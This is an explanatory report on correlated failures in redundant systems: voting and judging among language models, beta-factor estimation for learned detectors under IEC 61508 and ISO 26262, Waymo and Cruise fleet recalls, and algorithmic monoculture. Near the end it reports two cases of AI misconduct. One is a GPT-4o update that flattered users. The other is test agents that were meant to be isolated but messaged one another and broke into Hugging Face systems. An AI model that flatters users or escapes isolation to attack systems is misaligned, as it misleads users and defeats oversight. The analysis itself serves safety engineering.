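If N estimates have errors of the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r, then the variance of their average is

(σ²/N) · (1 + (N − 1)r)

Independent estimates would need only a smaller number of voters to reach the same variance. This effective number is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the error correlation r for four small open models from different developers. The models answered two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Copies of the same model sometimes disagreed because they sampled their answers, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.68. Ten copies are therefore equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent voters. Between different models the correlation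 was 0.40, so ten voters with that correlation would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters.

| Error correlation | 3 voters | 10 voters | 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.40 (different models) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 (copies of one model) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The effective number of voters cannot exceed 1/r, however many voters there are. Begin and colleagues also had copies of one model bet on the answers in a simulated market. With 5 to 40 copies, the market was right 66 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a single copy.

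A lower correlation is not always an improvement. When Begin and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.5, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.21, but accuracy also fell from 69.5 to 61.9 percent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the same formula to repeated attempts at competition mathematics, where eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent attempts. Assigning a different problem-solving strategy to each attempt did not help.

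According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a model that reasons before answering is wrong less often, but two wrong answers to the same problem are more likely to match. Repeated agreement is then weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

The effective number uses only the average correlation, so it may not reveal questions that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions, and all of them were wrong on 16, or 3.3 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to their average correlation of 0.46 predicts far fewer such questions, and the gap remains when the pool is limited to one model per developer. No method of choosing among the 15 answers could exceed 96.7 percent accuracy on this test. The 3.3 percent figure is a rough estimate because it rests on 16 questions, and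 its 95 percent interval is 1.9 to 5.4 percent.

On the Colombian law questions, the majority answer of the 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right 90.5 percent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but you can't tell which one from the votes. Manrique and colleagues blame correlated errors, since the failing models chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

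Unequal skill also lowered the accuracy of the vote. The weakest model was right on only 57.7 percent of the questions, and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. But if models with these accuracies had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time, so the weak models alone cannot explain the low accuracy. The vote was still more accurate than 11 of the 15 models, so it would help a user who did not know which model was best. Manrique and colleagues' claim that voting does not help is therefore too strong.

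### Possible causes

Preference tuning is the only one of the usual explanations that has had a controlled test. Developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the one that people or another model preferred. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model, before and after this step. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

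This is good evidence that preference tuning makes a model repeat its own mistakes. It does not show that the tuning makes models from different developers more alike, because Begin and colleagues compared copies of the same model. Testing that would require comparing two developers' models with each other before and after tuning. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models tuned to follow instructions, which fits the explanation but could have other causes.

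Shared web text is a plausible cause, since developers train on much of the same public internet and a misconception common there can reach every model. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models on separate collections of text, which none of these studies did. Spiro offers indirect evidence. On questions settled before ChatGPT, people's forecasting biases across five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the models, but five topics are too few to support much of a conclusion. The image networks described earlier give somewhat better support, because their errors differed most when they learned from separately collected data.

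Models may also learn mistakes from one another's output. Goel and colleagues compared models only across developers to avoid pairs in which one was built from the other, but a company can also train on a competitor's answers. Text-unicorn and Palmyra made nearly identical errors, which suggests a common origin but does not identify it. Architecture seems to matter less, as Goel and colleagues found that changing it may not be enough to make errors diverse.

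Bad questions can also make models appear to agree on mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer will appear to make the same error. Manrique and colleagues inspected their ten hardest questions and found that two required a document the models had not received, one depended on a court ruling from after the models' training, and one contained the option "thirty percent (10%)". But the vote missed about 48 questions, so these ten account for only about a fifth of its errors. Bad questions could matter more in the pool of 15 leading models, where the finding depends on just 16 questions.

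### One model checking another

Developers often use a language model to judge other models' answers, because human judges are slow and expensive. A judge cannot catch a mistake it would make itself. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), three leading models from different developers were 91 to 93 percent accurate as judges, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different developers as between judges from the same one.

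Suppose a model and its checker each err on 8 percent of yes-or-no questions, and the checker also errs on about 60 percent of the questions the model gets wrong. Comparing their answers reduces undetected errors from 8 percent of questions to about 4.8 percent. If their errors were independent, it would reduce them to 0.64 percent. The checker also raises a false alarm on the roughly 3.2 percent of questions that it alone gets wrong.

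Shared mistakes also distort test scores. Imagine a judge that marks 100 multiple-choice answers by comparing them with its own.

| Model's answer | Judge's own answer | Questions | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 9, if 60% of the wrong answers match |

The model answers 70 questions correctly, but the judge gives it a score of 74. If the model's and the judge's wrong answers matched only a third of the time, as they would by chance, the two kinds of marking error would cancel and the score would be 70. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related models. They also found that judges underrated more accurate models, sometimes marking those models' correct answers as wrong.

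Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent against 41 percent). After allowing for accuracy, all nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to the judge's own. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore not enough to prevent this bias.

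These results may not apply to tasks where checking is much easier than answering. A model that cannot find a route through a maze may still be able to confirm that a proposed route works. Goel and colleagues expect similarity to matter in such tasks too, but they did not test this.

A judge model relies less on its own knowledge when it is given the correct answers. Manrique and colleagues gave their two judges reference answers written by legal experts. One of the judges, GLM 5.2, was also one of the models under test, but human experts who scored answers without knowing which model had written them produced much the same ranking. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every combination of judge and model against correct answers before relying on the scores. Developers can do this with a small sample, as long as the correct answers come from people or from a direct test, such as running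 the code, rather than from another language model.

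## How is common-cause failure analysed among learned components?

Engineers analyse common-cause failure by listing what redundant channels share and estimating how often a shared cause makes them fail together. For hardware, IEC 61508 provides a checklist for making this estimate from the list. Learned channels share other things, such as training images and labelling rules, and engineers have to estimate their rate of common-cause failure by counting the errors the channels make together.

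### The beta factor

The beta factor β is the fraction of a channel's failures that also affect the redundant channels. If a channel fails at rate λ, βλ is the rate of shared failures and (1 − β)λ is the rate of failures that affect only that channel.

Consider again two relays, either of which can cut the current. Each has one undetected dangerous failure per million hours, and the plant tests them once a year (T = 8,760 hours). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the formula from IEC 61508-6 for such a pair. Without its terms for repair time and self-tests, the average probability of failure on demand is

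PFD = (1 − β)²(λT)²/3 + βλT/2

The first term covers two independent failures between tests. The second covers common-cause failures, for which the pair behaves like a single relay that fails at the rate βλ.

| β | Independent double failures, per 100,000 demands | Shared causes, per 100,000 demands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 2.5 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
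| 10% | 2.1 | 43.8 | 45.9 |

At a β of 5 percent, shared causes account for nine tenths of the total, and the calculated figure moves from the SIL 4 band to the SIL 3 band. The second relay makes the function about 18 times more reliable instead of 170. A pair can never be more than 1/β times as reliable as one relay, however rarely the relays fail independently.

### The checklist in Annex D

Annex D of IEC 61508-6 helps engineers choose β. They answer questions about the design, each "yes" earns points, and the total determines β. The draft annex (IEC, 1997) gives 20 points for thorough environmental testing, 7.5 for sensors that use different physical principles and 2 for logic channels whose designers did not communicate.

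| Score | β for logic | β for sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 120 or above | 0.5% | 1% |

Self-tests can justify a lower β. If a cooling fan stops, two computers will overheat, but probably at different times. A self-test that detects the first failure can shut the plant down before the second computer fails. The checklist therefore splits the points into X, for measures that self-tests make more effective, and Y, for the rest. For failures that self-tests can detect, the score is X(Z + 1) + Y, where Z is at most 2 and depends on how thorough and frequent the tests are. One example in the draft has X = 33.5 and Y = 25.5. The sum, 59, gives a β of 2 percent, but with Z = 2 the score is 126 and β falls to 0.5 percent.

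These values are based on engineering judgement, because IEC knew of no data on shared hardware failures that could be used to calibrate them. Field data collected later suggest that they can be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reviews about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It recommends β values of 11 to 20 percent for equipment that an industry handbook had assigned 5 to 7 percent. Of 279 dangerous undetected failures of shutdown valves, 68 were part of common-cause events. The number of such events also varied greatly between installations. Hauge and colleagues criticise the checklist's bands as coarse, because improving one answer, such as the one on channel separation, usually leaves β unchanged.

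Annex D covers only hardware. The draft warns engineers not to use its β for software failures, which another part of the standard addresses through development measures. This matters for learned components because two computers of different makes in separate cabinets might have a β of 1 percent while running the same frozen network, which would make the same mistakes on both.

### Dependent failure analysis in cars

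Part 9 of ISO 26262, which is due for revision (ISO, 2018), directs carmakers to analyse dependent failures but does not convert the result into a failure rate. Engineers look for dependent failure initiators, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs* defines as single root causes that make several elements fail. They also look for coupling factors, the links through which a cause reaches more than one element. In an example from Hauge and colleagues, the root cause is a calibration mistake and the coupling factor is that one operator calibrates every level sensor on a tank. Engineers can correct the calibration procedure or have someone else calibrate the second sensor.

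Dependent failures also include cascading failures, in which one component's failure causes another to fail, as lecture notes from the Norwegian university NTNU explain. The Tempe crash involved a cascade, because each change of label made the path predictor discard the woman's earlier positions. In ISO 26262, "freedom from interference" means the absence of cascading failures, while "independence" also requires the absence of common-cause failures.

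ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. Developers may split a requirement between separate elements, for example by replacing one ASIL D requirement with two ASIL B requirements, but only if the elements are sufficiently independent. A shared cause of failure undermines the reason for accepting the lower levels.

*DFA failure initiators*, a working checklist from the open-source car software project Eclipse S-CORE, begins with shared resources, such as software libraries that a function and its safety mechanism both use. A pretrained network that developers adapt for two channels is a similar shared resource.

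### What learned channels share

Learned channels can share a power supply or a hot cabinet, so the hardware analysis is still necessary. The table lists eight more causes that matter for two pedestrian detectors.

| Shared cause | Example of a joint failure | How to detect it | How to weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Neither collection contains backlit pedestrians | Count the images by condition, then test both detectors on new ones | Collect data separately, in different places and seasons |
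| Labelling rules | The rules leave out people on scooters | Have a second team write rules and compare them | Use separate rules and annotators for each channel |
| Pretrained base | Both detectors inherit a feature that confuses people with posts | Trace where the weights came from and compare errors with those of an unrelated network | Use different bases, or train one detector from scratch |
| Simulator | Simulated pedestrians never carry umbrellas | Re-create simulated scenes on a test track | Use a second simulator, or train one channel only on real data |
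| Sensor | Dirt on the windscreen covers both cameras | Cover each sensor in turn and see which channels fail | Use another physical principle and another mounting place |
| Weather | Spray hides a person from camera and lidar | Count joint misses separately for each kind of weather | Add a sensor that spray affects less, or slow down |
| Operating-domain definition | Both teams assume that people cross only at crossings | Compare the definition with accident reports and recorded drives | Have separate teams define the conditions |
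| Update process | One release gives both detectors the same wrong labels | Repeat the joint test before every release | Update one channel at a time |

Shared training data can mislead two networks even when no category is missing from the data. The National Academies describe a system that used snow in the background as evidence for a bear when telling bears from dogs. A second network trained on the same pictures could easily learn the same shortcut. Developers can test for this by replacing the backgrounds and checking whether both networks change their answers.

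Labelling rules are harder to check, because test images labelled under the same rules would not reveal the joint misses. The National Academies recommend that a separate verification team set its own data requirements and collect its own data. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently, and regard good agreement as an important sign that the requirements are valid. However, programmers who never met still made mistakes on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, so agreement between teams could also mean that they all forgot the same thing, such as people on scooters.

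A shared simulator is a problem because developers use simulation most for situations that are too rare or dangerous to record. An unrealistic simulation could therefore weaken both channels in the emergencies that the second channel is there to handle.

A car may also have a detector that decides whether the weather and road are within its operating domain, the conditions its designers intended. According to the National Academies, such a detector will make errors of its own if it relies on machine learning. If it shares a camera with the pedestrian detector, fog could make the car miss both the pedestrian and the fog. A separate visibility sensor would make the two detectors less likely to fail together.

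The Annex D checklist gives points if different people maintain each channel at different times. Developers can stagger updates in the same way, updating one network and repeating the joint test before updating the other. This gives them a chance to find a mistake before it affects both channels.

### Estimating beta from joint misses

A frozen detector does not wear out between tests, so the test interval T disappears from the formula. If each of two detectors misses a share p of demands, then

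Pr(both miss) = (1 − β)²p² + βp

Suppose each detector misses 1 percent of demands and both miss the same 0.3 percent. If they failed independently, both would miss only 0.01 percent. Because the first term is tiny, β is approximately the joint rate divided by the single rate, 0.003/0.01 = 0.3. When one detector misses a pedestrian, the other has a 30 percent chance of missing the same one. Adding the second detector therefore reduces missed demands by a factor of about 3, rather than the 100 expected if failures were independent. Machida's α, the share of the better network's errors that the other also makes, is the same quantity.

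According to Bloomfield and colleagues' summary of the experiments, a diverse pair of conventional programs fails 10 to 100 times less often on average than a single program, which corresponds to a β of 0.1 to 0.01. The ImageNet results described earlier give a β of about 0.8 for a retrained copy and 0.55 for the most different pair, but the error rates are so high that even independent classifiers would share about a quarter of their errors.

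Estimates of β are imprecise when misses are rare. In 10,000 independent demands, the first detector would miss about 100, and the second would also miss about 30 of those. The 95 percent interval for β is then 0.21 to 0.40. With 1,000 demands and 3 joint misses out of 10, the interval is 0.07 to 0.65. To claim with 95 percent confidence that β is below 0.05, engineers need to observe 59 misses by the first detector, none of them shared by the second. If the first detector misses one demand in 10,000, that takes about 590,000 demands.

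β also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose each detector misses 0.5 percent of pedestrians in clear weather and half of them in fog, and that the misses are independent within each kind of weather.

| Share of demands in fog | Each detector misses | Both miss | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.005 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.25% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 3.0% | 1.25% | 0.42 |

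The detectors are the same in every row. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, variation in difficulty is enough to produce joint failures. A test drive without fog would make the pair look almost independent. Engineers get a more useful result if they measure the rate of joint misses in each condition, run extra tests in the difficult ones, and weight each rate by how often that condition occurs.

Improving the detectors can raise β. If the developers remove half of the misses that are not shared, each detector's miss rate falls from 1 to 0.65 percent, but the joint rate stays at 0.3 percent, so β rises from 0.3 to 0.46. For hardware, IEC can expect shared failures to fall along with the others because parts that break less often need fewer repairs, which gives technicians fewer chances to make the same mistake on both channels. This reasoning does not apply to learned detectors, so developers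 cannot assume that β stays the same when they improve a model.

Self-tests can lower β for the two overheating computers, but they are unlikely to do so for the two detectors. Both detectors miss the pedestrian at the same moment, and neither has a fault that a self-test would report.

### Two learned channels with different sensors

Some developers multiply the error rates of channels that use different sensors, as Werling and colleagues did in their three-sensor braking example. They calculated a failure probability of about 1.1 in 100,000 from average miss probabilities of about 0.002. A β of 1 percent, the lowest value in the Annex D table for sensors, would add 2 in 100,000 and nearly triple the result.

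Components whose sensors use different physical principles can be expected to fail together less often, but most of the eight causes can remain. The same annotators may have labelled the camera and lidar data, and one team may have defined the operating domain for both. Bloomfield and colleagues advise against assuming independence and recommend using experimental data on joint failures where possible. They still favour sensors from different manufacturers on separate channels, so that less trust is needed in any single learned component.

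The two channels can also check each other. On the golf cart studied by Bloomfield and colleagues, one function recognises objects and another measures distance. The second should return a plausible distance when the first detects an object, and no distance when there is no object. This check reveals some errors, but not those where both functions miss a pedestrian.

An equal split of the safety requirement is hardest to justify for this architecture. Two ASIL B detectors can replace one ASIL D detector only if joint misses are rare enough. Developers have to demonstrate this for the pair, because separate test results for each channel do not establish how often both miss together.

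### A learned channel with a simple monitor

A conventional monitor avoids several of the shared causes because it has no training data, labels or pretrained base in common with the learned channel. For example, it might follow an engineer's rule to brake whenever a radar measures a solid object within the car's stopping distance. The monitor and the learned channel can still fail together because of bad weather, a shared mounting location or the same wrong assumption about where people walk. Bloomfield and colleagues consider some form of trusted checker essential for guaranteeing a high level of safety.

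The monitor's average performance can be misleading. Suppose it detects 99 percent of all pedestrians but only 60 percent of those the learned channel misses, perhaps because both have trouble with children half hidden by a hedge. If the learned channel misses 1 percent of all pedestrians, both miss 0.4 percent. Multiplying their average miss rates would give 0.01 percent.

Developers can avoid this difficulty by putting the whole safety requirement on the monitor. If the monitor meets the target alone, the safety claim doesn't rely on the learned channel and needs no value for β. Developers then only have to show that the learned channel can't disable or overrule the monitor. In Uber's test car, by contrast, Volvo's emergency braking switched off while Uber's system was driving.

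But a simple rule may be too cautious or may not exist. A radar that cannot tell a large cardboard box from a child will stop the car for both. No rule that simple can check whether a network has read a medical scan correctly. Where a safe rule exists and the system can tolerate some unnecessary stops, I think the monitor is the best of the three architectures, because its safety claim depends least on joint errors being rare.

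### Voting among several models

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* proposes using 3f + 1 modules to tolerate f faulty ones, so four modules tolerate one fault. In one of its examples, four of a car's five modules classify an object as a plastic bag, while the fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake. The car drives on, which is right if the fifth module is mistaken. But if the other four were trained on the same images, they may all make the same mistake, and the vote would then overrule the only correct module.

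The paper recommends diverse models but also suggests flagging or restarting a module whose output differs from the others too often. This rule could penalise the most diverse module for the difference that makes it useful. A restarted module may also copy its current state from the others, which could pass on an error. The Annex D checklist gives points to channels that exchange only diagnostic and voting data.

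Adding modules to a majority vote does little to prevent failures from a shared cause. If each of five modules misses 1 percent of pedestrians independently, a majority will miss about 1 in 100,000. If 30 percent of those misses instead come from causes that affect all five modules (β = 0.3), the majority will miss about 300 in 100,000, and further modules will not reduce this. Annex D makes the same simplifying assumption that a shared cause affects every channel. In practice, a cause may affect two modules or four, so developers need to know how often the modules in each group large enough to decide the vote fail together.

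For hardware, IEC 61508 increases β by half when two of three channels must work. In an example from The 61508 Association, this raises β for three pressure sensors from 10 to 15 percent and their failure probability from 0.000236 to 0.000344. The adjustment makes sense because any two failed sensors can make the vote fail.

A split requirement for three voting models would likewise need evidence about every pair. Developers could instead let any one model trigger the brakes. This gives the best protection against misses, but every model's false alarms would then stop the car.

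### Methods published since 2018

*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 papers published from 2011 to 2018 and compared them with nine properties that IEC 61508-3 expects of safety-related software. None of the papers focused on defence against common-cause failure.

Later studies by Machida, and by Nagao and Machida, examine joint errors and supply parts of a method, but they do not provide a checklist for predicting β from how developers built the networks.

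*A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) adds 33 questions to the 37 in the 2010 edition of Annex D. It also replaces the annex's scoring, because the standard gives no derivation for the points. Most of the new questions concern human factors and programmable controllers, though one asks whether the channels run separately developed software. The proposed maximum β is 10 percent for an industry with a strong safety culture and 30 percent for one with a poor safety culture. The two detectors in the example above have a β of 30 percent, which is the maximum even for a poor safety culture.

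The third edition of IEC 61508 may bring further guidance, since the draft of Part 2 includes an annex on common-cause failure analysis (IEC, 2025). According to the British standards body BSI, the draft covers one class of AI software directly and a second class only together with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440.

The eight causes in the table could become questions in a checklist for learned channels. To assign points to each question, researchers would need to measure joint misses for many pairs of networks, changing one shared cause at a time.

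## What happens when every deployed copy runs the same model?

When every deployed copy runs the same model, every copy has the same defects, so one triggering condition can make many of them fail. For example, an input that makes both channels fail in one car will do the same in every car of the fleet that receives it. If the copies meet the condition at different times, the failures occur one at a time and look random in the statistics, but copies that meet it at the same time fail simultaneously.

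### One failure a day, or 10,000 in one day

Suppose each vehicle in a fleet of 10,000 fails on 1 day in 10,000. If the trigger is local, such as an oddly loaded trailer, the vehicles encounter it separately and the fleet has about one failure a day. If the trigger reaches every vehicle on the same day, such as a mistake in a shared map, the fleet still averages one failure a day, but all 10,000 failures happen on a single day about once every 27 years.

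| | Separate triggers | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per vehicle | 1 day in 10,000 | 1 day in 10,000 |
| Average failures per day in the fleet | 1 | 1 |
| Days without any failure | 37% | 99.99% |
| Failures on the worst day in 27 years | about 7 | 10,000 |

The failure rate per vehicle does not show this difference because the expected number of failures is the same whether or not they are correlated. But correlation multiplies the variance of the daily count by 1 + (N − 1)r, as it did for the votes of language models. Here N is the number of vehicles and r is the correlation between the failures of any two. In this fleet, a correlation of only 0.001 makes the variance 11 times as large as it would be if failures were independent.

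A record with no failures can mislead in the same way. With the shared trigger, the fleet has a 90 percent chance of running for three years without a failure. Those three years contain about 11 million vehicle-days but only about 1,100 independent trials, one per day. An engineer who treated the vehicle-days as independent and applied the 3/n rule would claim a failure rate 365 times lower than the true one.

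### Recalls of driverless cars

US law requires manufacturers to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and a software update counts as a recall. The table covers eight recalls by Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

| Filing | Trigger | Vehicles | How the defect came to light | Correction |
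|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, April 2023 | An articulated vehicle | 300 | A collision with a bus | Update within 2 days |
| Cruise, November 2023 | A collision with a pedestrian low on the ground | 950 | A pedestrian's injury | Fleet paused after 24 days, update ready within a month |
| Waymo, February 2024 | A pickup truck on tow, facing backwards at an angle | 444 | Two collisions with the same truck | Update 9 to 32 days later |
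| Waymo, December 2025 | A stopped school bus | 3,067 | Monitoring, a television video, a school district | Update complete 8 weeks after the first known case |
| Waymo, May 2026 | A flooded road with a higher speed limit | 3,791 | One empty car drove on into the water | Operating limits the same day, final remedy still to come |
| Waymo, July 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | At least 13 entries on three days | Freeway limits, then an update 6 weeks after the last of these days |
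| Waymo, November 2026 | A police officer directing traffic, briefly out of sight | 4,488 | A collision | Update complete after 6 months |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries in six weeks | Freeway driving suspended, update in development |

Waymo also recalled 672 vehicles in June 2024 after one hit a utility pole, and 1,212 in May 2025 over collisions with gates and chains.

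On a recall form, the manufacturer reports what percentage of the vehicles have the defect. The percentage may be low for a mechanical part, because only some parts in a batch are bad. Cruise and Waymo reported 100 percent on their forms.

### Defects that cars met separately

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car therefore tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her forward, when it should have stayed still.

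After three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. A car that drives 100 miles a day would need at least 270 years to cover that distance, but 950 such cars cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months. Only the software links these collisions, so to a statistician they would look like random events with a low rate.

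Cruise's collision with a bus in March 2023 had a similar pattern. An earlier *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) from Cruise gives the number of affected units, 300, and their software versions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) states that the software could mispredict how articulated vehicles move, and that this had caused no other collision.

Waymo introduced its school-bus defect in a software update. Its cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts the behaviour of other road users. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly registered that they were blocking it, and drove on while its red lights were flashing. The old feature and the new prediction method together caused the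 failure, so an engineer who tested either one alone might not have found it.

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. An Atlanta television station broadcast a video of another that month, and the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases, according to Michigan Public (2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, while analysing why such cases had become more frequent. Any single case could have looked like an isolated misjudgement, but the increase across the fleet pointed to a common cause.

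### Defects that cars met together

On December 11, 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo (2024) explained that the software had mispredicted the pickup's path because of its odd orientation. Both cars ran the same model, so the second collision was close to certain once the second car came up behind the pickup.

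Construction zones produced larger groups of failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists five events in Phoenix on April 19, 2026, in which Waymo cars drove past signs for a closed ramp and into planned freeway works. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. A construction site stays in place for hours, so every car on that route encounters the same trigger until someone intervenes.

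### The San Francisco power cut

The largest group of stopped cars formed on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights there. No car misread the dark lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for an answer.

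Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute, and each of 800 cars sends one request over two hours. If the requests are spread evenly, about 7 arrive per minute and nobody waits long. If all 800 cars ask at once, the last one waits 40 minutes.

A spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages, each lasting at least two minutes according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is evidently the number of stoppages, not cars. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

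Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, told Fortune (2025) that the failure was in managing so many cars at once, not in the cars' software. That seems right, and it makes the case harder to analyse for safety. An engineer who examined one car would class stopping to ask for help as a safe response. The danger appears only when the analysis covers the whole fleet and its support staff. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which it warned is hard for an operator that treats each vehicle as independent.

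Waymo suspended its service during the outage. Three days later it announced an update that gives all its cars information about power cuts, so that they send fewer requests.

### One correction for every copy

A shared model spreads a defect to every copy, but it also lets the developer correct the defect in every copy. Human drivers, by contrast, learn little from another driver's mistake on a flooded road. On April 20, 2026, a Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down but did not stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted where and when all 3,791 of its cars could drive in such conditions that same day. Waymo owns the cars, so it did not have to wait for individual owners to bring them in for service.

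An incomplete correction reaches every copy just as quickly. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the school-bus incidents had happened after the update. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The flood limits did not fully fix the flooding problem either. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

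The construction problem also came back. Waymo had finished updating its cars by June 29, but that autumn three of them entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then left freeways in all its markets. The recall that followed covers 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The count of 11 entries comes from a summary of the filing by the car site AutoSpies (*Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, 2026). Waymo was still developing the remedy when it announced the recall (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, 2026).

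Waymo's record supports exida's doubt that corrections remove systematic failures permanently. "School buses" and "construction zones" each cover many different situations, so an update may correct the cases that engineers have seen but miss others of the same kind.

### General models

A general language model has far more users than Waymo has cars. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. Almost any personal conversation could trigger this behavior, so users encountered it at the same time.

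OpenAI described the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI had earlier tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update.

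Copies that can communicate raise a further problem. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

These 700 failures cannot be treated as independent, because the agents had similar origins and what one agent wrote could change what others did. The proportion that joined does not separate the two influences, since 1,200 isolated agents, each with a 58 percent chance of joining, would also produce about 700 participants. To measure the messages' effect, researchers would have to run the same agents without messages. The fleet example has no such effect, because a car that misreads a construction zone does not cause other cars to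 misread it.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field grows the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that an algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a shock like that disease.

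In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or with an algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its own ranking.

In a small example of the effect, firms choose among three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0. For each pair a ranking puts in the wrong order, its probability is multiplied by 0.5 if human evaluators produce it and by 0.46 if the algorithm does. The algorithm is therefore slightly more accurate, putting the best candidate first 60 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for human evaluators. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

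| | Other firm uses its own evaluators | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluators | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

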